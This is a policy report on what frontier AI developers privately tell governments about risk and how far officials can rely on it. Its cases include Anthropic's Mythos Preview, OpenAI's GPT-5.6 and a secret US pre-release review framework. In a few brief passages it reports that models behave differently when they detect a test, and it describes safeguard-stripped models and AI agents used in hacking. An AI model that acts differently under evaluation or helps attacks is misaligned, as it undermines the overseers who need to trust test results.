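# What AI developers privately tell governments about frontier risk, and how far officials can rely on it

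## What governments need to know, and why developers know it first

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known in AI policy as developers. Governments have to judge how dangerous the models are, and they depend on developers for much of what they know. Some of that information is public, and some reaches officials through private briefings, which are non-public meetings or documents in which a developer tells officials about a model, an incident or a risk it expects. Officials combine this information with what they can find out for themselves to form an official assessment, which is a government's stated view of how large a risk is.

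In March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The model was very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure against hackers, before any external release, according to a company official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). But on 21 April, two weeks after the public announcement, CISA still had no access to the model, two sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

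An agency in that position has to decide whether to warn hospitals and banks before it has been able to test anything itself. If it tells them to drop other work and patch their systems, they spend money and the agency risks its credibility on the basis of a company's account of its own product. If it waits and the account is right, attackers may break in before the systems are patched.

Some officials acted quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic's Mythos AI can spot weaknesses in almost every computer on earth* reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met privately with the heads of large banks in the week of the announcement to discuss Mythos and similar risks. CSC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), an advisory from the Isle of Man's government cyber centre, urged organisations to tighten their security but also stated that nobody had yet evaluated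 the model independently.

California's bulletin shows how an official assessment can come to rely on a developer's word. On 28 April, the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center issued Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which advises public bodies on what to do at once and over the next 30 to 90 days. Most of its claims about the model are attributed with "Anthropic reports" or similar wording, and each page carries a notice that the center does not guarantee accuracy. The opening summary cites Anthropic for the claim of a major jump in cyber capability. A page later, the center makes nearly the same claim in its own voice, without having described any test of its own in between.

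### Three kinds of information

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview mixed claims that an official would have to check in quite different ways.

A capability result is a measurement of what a model can do on a defined test. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders can check much of this themselves. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it, so they know whether it was real. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a given text. Once the company releases the text describing a flaw, readers can recompute the code and confirm that the description hasn't changed since April.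 A match proves that Anthropic had the description then, but someone would have to run the model to establish that the flaw is serious and that the model found it without help from engineers.

The exact wording of a capability result can change how dangerous a model seems. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports two accounts of the same exercise. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". In June 2026, after Warner's statement, a US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Anyone who heard only Warner's account would rate the danger much higher.

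An incident report describes something a model did, or someone did with it, that the developer had not authorised. Late in 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) to hack roughly 30 targets around the world. According to Axios's summary of the disclosure, the AI handled 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. The victims can confirm that someone broke in, but the best evidence of how much of the work the AI did is the record of what the attackers asked the model to do, and the developer holds that record. Near misses are even harder to check because there is no victim to come forward.

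Finally, a risk forecast is a judgement about what future models will do or what harm will follow, which no present test can settle. Anthropic's warning that large attacks had become much more likely in 2026 was such a forecast, so officials could ask for the reasoning behind it but could not test it. Even the end of the year will not clearly show whether it was right. If no large attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have frightened enough people into patching their systems to prevent one.

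In practice, developers make these kinds of claim together. In its announcement, Anthropic described the flaws the model had found, then immediately predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Confirming the flaws gives an official only a little support for the prediction, because a count of software flaws doesn't show how quickly rival developers will catch up or what criminals and hostile states will then choose to do.

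### What developers know and outsiders do not

The underlying problem is usually called information asymmetry, which means that one side of a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official description of it. The report is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writing team had full discretion over the content, though several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were among the reviewers. According to the report, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private.

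Training data is less obviously relevant than test results, but it bears directly on risk. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. A model that refuses to answer questions about a pathogen may never have learned the answers, or it may have learned both the answers and to refuse. The second case is more worrying because users can sometimes get round a refusal, for example by asking in a language that was rare in the training data. An official who sees only the refusal doesn't know what was filtered out, but the developer does.

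Developers are also the first to know about problems that arise during development. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently in each. Engineers who have watched their model do this know to discount its good behaviour in tests. A ministry that receives the same test results without that history will find them more reassuring than it should.

Developers have respectable reasons for keeping some of this private. Bengio and colleagues name the protection of intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model itself. The Mythos case adds another, since Anthropic would have given attackers a list of flaws to exploit if it had described the ones nobody had yet fixed. But secrecy can also hide practices that a company would rather not defend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.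 Outsiders cannot tell which kind of reason a company has for withholding information.

Outside researchers mostly study what developers let them study, because it is close to impossible for them to repeat a developer's experiments as they could in most sciences. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020. On that trend, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

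Developers themselves do not fully understand what they have built. Bengio and colleagues put gaps in scientific understanding ahead of information asymmetry in their list of difficulties. They note that researchers cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended or explain why they produce a particular output, and that existing tests can miss dangerous abilities. A developer can therefore be candid and still be wrong. Full disclosure would give the government what the company knows, but both would still know less than they would like.

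The possible contents of fuller disclosure are fairly well understood. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists items ranging from training runs still in progress to the results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and cases in which a company's own safety procedures failed. The lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from inside a company with trade secrets to protect. The paper compares AI with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and finance, where they have privileged access to new products. As an example of what happens without such access, it cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address foundation models, the broad class to which frontier models belong.

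### Models that stay inside the company

The gap between what developers and governments know is widest when a developer uses a model only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system is in use and producing value, but only for the organisation that made it. After a public release, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about the model that the company does not control. Outsiders have no such evidence about a model in internal use, so they learn of it when the company decides to tell them or when something leaks. Mythos was not purely internal before its announcement in April, since some partner companies were already using it, but it also became known through a leak, when Fortune obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post describing the model.

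The systems that outsiders cannot see may also have the most freedom to act. Because the users are employees rather than strangers, a company may let them use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. It may also let a model read its private code, change some of it, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders would learn little about such a system by testing the public version. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

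Even an accurate description goes out of date. Developers release public products in versions because customers need them to stay the same for a while, but an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses its system in January, retrains it and connects it to new tools through February, and by March has a substantially different system, though no single change seemed worth reporting. Laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to report some information about internal use, mostly in summary form. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. They also grant that it is hard to separate internal use from testing, because the same activity is often both, and that a clumsy rule would burden ordinary research.

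### Who receives the information

Kolt and colleagues wrote that to use sensitive reports, a government body must be able to keep them secure, understand them, act on them and judge them impartially. They doubted that a single body should receive all the information, and in practice it goes to several.

- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since 2026 its formal name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
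- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, part of the Defense Department. It both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so a model that finds software flaws is a threat to it and also a tool.
- CISA is the civilian agency for cyber defence, and the one that companies running power, water or payment systems look to for warnings.
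- The White House Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates US cyber policy. Its head, Sean Cairncross, led the administration's response to the new models, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

Their resources differ widely. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This worries people who want CAISI's findings kept free of politics, but others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.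 CISA has lost more than a third of its workforce.

### Why officials can neither ignore the information nor simply believe it

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune (2026) that the most striking thing about the Mythos affair was "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". Officials probably could not have avoided that reliance in March, because Anthropic had not released the model and chose who could try it. Some partner companies had been using it for several weeks by the time of the announcement, but also on Anthropic's terms. If officials had refused to listen, they would have faced the same decision with less information. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

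Yet the company that supplies the evidence also sells the product and has views on policy. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned its discussions with US officials, then argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic may well believe this, and it may be right, but it is still a developer telling a government that the success of American developers is a matter of national security.

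The leaked draft described Mythos as "far ahead" of every other model in cyber capabilities, but in June more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories also had a stake, since they wanted the government to lift an order that had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all customers. Both statements could have been true when they were made, because three months had passed, long enough for other developers to have narrowed the gap. A tester with access to the rival models could settle this disagreement about capability by giving them the same tasks. An official who had to decide in March how likely a major attack was before the end of the year had no such test.

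## How private briefings and voluntary testing agreements work

Most of what officials learn about an unreleased model comes voluntarily from its developer. In the United States, executives talk to senior officials and lawmakers, companies hold classified sessions with congressional staff, and some developers let government testers use the model. An executive order in June 2026 was meant to make early access a regular process, but the White House has refused to publish the terms.

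### Briefings by executives

On 21 July 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief the Trump administration and members of Congress in Washington the following week on its next family of models. Altman planned to spend part of the meetings on how the models would affect work, according to *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

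The White House was then finishing its plan for reviewing new models. OpenAI's Lehane told the same reporters that the process had to get leading American models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was due in Washington that week to lobby for his own plan, which resembled a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. An official who met either man would have been hearing about future models from someone who also wanted to influence how those models would be reviewed.

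Executives decide what to describe in a private briefing. Officials can ask any question, but they receive only an account of the model and nothing they can test. The public learns only what the company or the officials choose to tell reporters. Executives can decline to attend unless Congress subpoenas them. These meetings are probably useful mainly because they happen early. Altman discussed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model with the White House in early June, about three weeks before its first release, which gave officials time to ask for more than a briefing.

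### Classified sessions for congressional staff

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. According to Anews, which cited Axios, these were among the first briefings lawmakers had received from the two companies about the cyber threats posed by their new models. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to users in tiers.

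A committee aide said the discussions were mainly about what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an "industrial scale". Developers would benefit from government help against such copying, so they had something to gain even from a session about the dangers of their own products.

Classification lets a company discuss details that would help attackers if made public, such as unfixed flaws. It also prevents staff from repeating what they heard to an outside expert without clearance, even one who could have spotted a mistake. Separate sessions let each company speak more freely, but a rival can't object to a claim it never hears. The aide called the sessions "proactive engagement", which suggests that the companies came willingly. Nothing in the report indicates that the committee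 had demanded particular documents or test results.

In the same week, members of Congress attended another briefing, where they watched demonstrations of how models altered to get round their safeguards could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger said that what he had seen after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was "very scary". A demonstration is better evidence than a description because the audience sees the model's answers. But the presenter chooses the example, and a single striking answer doesn't show how often the method works or how much more help it gives than a search engine would.

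### Testing agreements

The written promises behind government testing began with the White House Voluntary AI Commitments of July 2023, which Amazon and other companies signed. The commitments relied on the companies to keep their word, and checking whether they did took some effort. Before a study planned for February 2025, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to ask Amazon for a statement on its progress.

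In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement by its parent agency, NIST, says the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer and to work on its recommendations with UK AISI, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A developer could therefore stop cooperating without breaking the law.

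The institute existed because of an executive order by President Biden, and Donald Trump repealed Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The agreements survived, but MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcements named five companies in all, not including Meta.

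Under the 2026 agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The word "may" leaves this choice to the developer. Testers can use such a version to find out what the model knows as well as what it refuses to answer.

Testing gives officials much more control than a briefing does. They choose the tasks, repeat them and try approaches that the developer didn't think of or would rather not show. But the developer decides which version to hand over and when, and a tester who receives a model a few days before release has time for only the most obvious questions.

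### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed an order on early access on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The final version was milder than an earlier plan that would have allowed 90 days for review.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and related tasks. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order as worded would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone make a biological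 weapon.

The other is a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days, under rules that protect their secrets and guard against theft by insiders. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

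The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which is usually earlier than the public release that press accounts often cite. Had Anthropic followed that sequence with Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model before the partner companies did. In fact, CISA still didn't have it weeks after those companies had begun using it. But 30 days is the maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply.

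The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule that the order creates. However, the clause does not cancel the government's powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them from the market. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that the voluntary framework might prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

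### What officials did with early access to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next release gave officials a chance to use early access before the framework existed. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

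In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman also spoke to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

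A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports that description, reporting that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while using only about a third as much output. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that this held "under the conditions tested" and that such tests could not capture every way people might use the model. Officials could have cited these results as grounds for either delay or release, depending on how much they feared what other people might get the model to do.

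On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Its announcement said OpenAI had shared their participation with the government, which suggests that OpenAI picked the partners and told officials who they were. The day before, Altman had written in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The memo describes a much larger role for the government, and it fits better with what Axios heard from its sources.

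OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). But its announcement said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the process as the quickest way to a wide release.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

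The official may well have been right about the law, but OpenAI had kept a finished product from most of its customers for 13 days and said the government had asked it to. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request before the release.

The episode shows why officials value early access. They heard about the model a month ahead, tested it before the public could use it and had the company's engineers nearby to answer questions. It also shows the risk of cooperating, since OpenAI's previews were followed by a delay it did not want. Another company might decide to show officials less or brief them later. But OpenAI avoided the export controls that had taken Anthropic's models off the market. Two cases with different companies and models are too few to tell whether openness helped.

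### A framework that only invited companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, although they also planned a public event to promote it.

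Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. They said that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

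Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Early versions change a lot, so officials may learn little about the finished product from testing them. But a review timed to a release could miss the models that worry Kwon and Casper, which companies use internally for months before release or never release.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch had set up the process without legislation and was now choosing which companies could release their products. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) quotes the group calling the process a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The White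 House rejects that description, saying that companies need no permission.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny. It describes a letter and index of 30 October, which Protect Democracy posted online. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page.

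The index lists the framework for reviewing the most capable models as a seven-page document dated 31 July. It also lists a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and the latest is from 17 September. The government says it derived the lists of partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Developers have therefore been giving officials customer names as well as access to models.

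### Whether the secrecy is justified

There is a good case for keeping part of the process secret. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, making the results less reliable. If it published a threshold, a company might stop just short of it. Foreign spies could use a list of organisations with early access to decide whom to break into first. A columnist at Semafor argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable in both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this head start private anyway.

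Secrecy can also make developers more candid. A company that expects its worst test results to reach newspapers or competitors has a reason to share less, and a voluntary system allows it to. A more transparent process could therefore leave officials knowing less about the models.

The critics do not generally ask for everything to be public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the framework. The 28 organisations that signed it range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They want to know the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing it only with the largest developers could disadvantage smaller and open-source labs and lead to regulatory capture, in which the industry shapes the rules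 to serve itself.

Because open models are excluded, this is probably less of a problem for open-source labs than the letter suggests, at least as far as the review goes. It remains a problem for smaller companies with closed models. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but a company that was not invited in August has to decide whether to ask before it knows what it would be agreeing to. Semafor reported industry concern that such companies might stay out for this reason. If they did, the government would get the least information from the developers it is already least familiar with.

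Three leading developers commented on a draft that the public has never seen, which raises the possibility of regulatory capture. Officials had good reason to consult the companies whose models they wanted to test, and there is no evidence that the companies used the opportunity to favour themselves. But no one can tell whether they did without comparing the draft with the final text.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the tests, the results and the customer lists than for the rules. An attacker would gain little from knowing which office decides, how long a review lasts, whether testers get a version without safeguards and what happens if they find something alarming. Publishing these rules also would not expose anything a developer had said in confidence. When the government withheld the framework, it did not claim the exemption for confidential business information, although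 it did claim it for the messages about partners.

It claimed instead that the framework was exempt on national security grounds, under a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and under privileges that protect internal deliberation and communications with the president. These claims fit poorly with what officials said earlier. In August a White House official defended the decision not to publish by telling Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified. Less than three months later, the letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that no part of any page could be released safely. Some of the seven pages may well be sensitive, but it is hard to believe that all of them are. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by 6 November.

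For now, even a company's statement that it has been through a review is hard to interpret. Neither the company nor the government has to publish the results or disclose whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its newer Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders could not tell from this how long the government had the model, what it tested or whether it was satisfied with the results.

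## What developers gain by overstating, understating or choosing what to say

When Altman called OpenAI's review of Astra "productive", he could leave out anything that had gone badly. Developers also choose what to leave out of private briefings. They have reasons both to hype their models and to reassure officials, though some critics assume they always do the first and others the second. A developer may want an official to believe both that its model is extraordinarily powerful and that the company has it under control.

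### Reasons to overstate

Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their warnings in September 2026, while investors were waiting for both companies to go public. In a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the listings and the midterm elections. A frightening claim can also be good advertising, since customers may want to pay for a model that is said to find flaws in every major operating system.

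A company preparing to list its shares has reason to stress what its model can do but play down what the model has already done without permission. News that a company's agents have broken into somebody else's servers suggests lawsuits, delays and weak controls. The same executive could therefore overstate the model's capabilities to an official and say too little about incidents.

Government contracts also give developers conflicting incentives. Agencies buy models as well as judge them, and a supplier gains by sounding capable. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* reports that Anthropic's defence work included collaboration with the NSA and a lucrative partnership announced in July 2025. The NSA's director now sets the threshold for early government access, so Anthropic describes its models' hacking abilities to an agency that has been its assessor and its partner.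 A supplier also has reason not to annoy its customer. Mint reported that Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration could cost it contracts worth billions of dollars.

A developer may also welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. If the law requires months of expensive testing, a company with billions of dollars can pay for it more easily than a start-up can. Rolfes said the largest companies also gain an advantage without such a law. By presenting themselves as the safest choice, he said, they attract investors, chipmakers and computing deals that might otherwise go to competitors, building "a wall or a moat" around themselves.

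Finally, developers gain when the government acts against their Chinese competitors. The White House memo that came up in the classified briefings of April 2026 alleged that China was copying American models on an "industrial scale". One way to copy a model, known as distillation, is to train another model on its answers to a very large number of questions. This avoids some of the cost of developing the same abilities from scratch.

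American developers could use the allegation to support requests they were already making. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that Anthropic's executives were in Washington in September 2025 pressing for export controls, which limit what technology American companies may sell abroad. The allegation could still be true. It appeared in a White House document, and the government may have had its own intelligence. It is also slightly embarrassing for a developer, because it implies that the company failed to prevent large-scale copying of its model.

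Officials could check part of the claim by asking developers for records of the accounts that sent the questions. To connect those accounts with a particular Chinese company, they would probably also need payment records or intelligence. It would be much harder to establish how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying rather than from its developer's own research. The answer matters for policy because blocking suspicious accounts would do little to slow a competitor that could progress without copying.

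### Reasons to understate

A company that tells officials its model is dangerous may have to wait to sell it. Executives preparing a briefing now know that GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days and that export controls took Anthropic's models off the market.

Liability gives companies another reason to be cautious about what they tell officials. If a model later causes harm, a written warning could help the victims argue that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Lawyers may therefore prefer vague documents or unrecorded conversations. This is an immediate concern for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both targets of a developing investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Keeping quiet also has legal risks, because a company that hid a known danger might look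 worse in court than one that disclosed it.

Companies that oppose regulation have little reason to give officials evidence in favour of it. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) to fight state AI rules, and that it plans to spend $65 million in 2026. This doesn't show that Meta has withheld anything from lawmakers.

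Even a company that asks for regulation may want less of it than its warnings suggest. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposal. According to Curi, the bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed, and it defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. Important state laws contain similar thresholds. Anthropic's head of public affairs later retreated from parts of the bill. An official who had heard only Amodei's speeches would probably have expected a tougher one.

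### Timing, topic and test

A developer can also mislead officials without telling them anything false, for instance by choosing when to speak. Curi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI routinely make announcements on Friday nights and publish blog posts on weekends, and that regulators wonder why. The companies may be trying to correct damaging stories quietly before they list shares, or they may have inexperienced teams who handle Washington badly. In October, Anthropic told US officials on a Thursday about safety incidents involving government websites, then published its account on Friday evening. That left officials about a day to check the company's version before the public read it.

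The choice of topic can matter even more. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, pushes aside dangers that already exist. Her main example was military AI, which she said people already use to kill. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with experts about the industry's influence over US policy, includes a similar point from a researcher. The researcher said that when people use language models for policing, surveillance or war, the developers treat those uses as somebody else's concern. Officials who accept this view may never ask developers about those uses.

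Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to show. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published both the hacking test on which the model rivalled Mythos Preview and the browser tests on which it fell short. Without saying anything false, a company could have shown officials only the hacking result to alarm them, or only the browser results to calm them.

A poor measure can have a similar effect even when a company reports every result. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics. A model could score well on that measure while its effects on jobs and inequality went unexamined. The interviews also include a warning that developers know far more than officials do about their own statistics and can produce more of them, so officials who argue only about the numbers are arguing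 where the company has the greatest advantage.

### What research on industry influence can show

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

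Agenda-setting means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, and experts in 15 interviews identified it as important. Experts raised direct advocacy in 13 interviews and information management in nine. Wei and colleagues define information management as sharing information selectively, controlling access to it, withholding it, or giving officials false or misleading information. Experts also raised influence over academics in ten interviews, influence over the media in seven, and the high status of technology executives in seven. Because the interviewer supplied the table, some experts may have agreed with items they would not have thought of themselves.

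Most examples of information management involve making a company look better. The experts mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that companies were silent about their training data, and that they claimed not to know how their data suppliers treated workers. They also described companies picking out favourable examples of responsible AI use. This fits what the experts feared from regulatory capture. Most worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

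Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first argument is weaker now, because companies that expect investors to buy their shares have much more to protect than they did in early 2024.

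Wei and colleagues add, citing earlier press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, a company may give officials a more reassuring account in private than it gives the public. However, most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy on AI.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is a larger study that used news coverage instead of interviews. It sorts the ways industry gains influence into 27 mechanisms in five categories, drawing on earlier research, media reports and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. One category allows for distortion in both directions. It includes "hyping technologies", which means promoting AI's abilities without evidence, and "undermining risks/harms", which means hiding or minimising dangers.

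They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had put together. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and had no match for the remaining 35. They discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

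The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it creates red tape (15%). Both are arguments for less regulation that don't depend on making AI sound dangerous.

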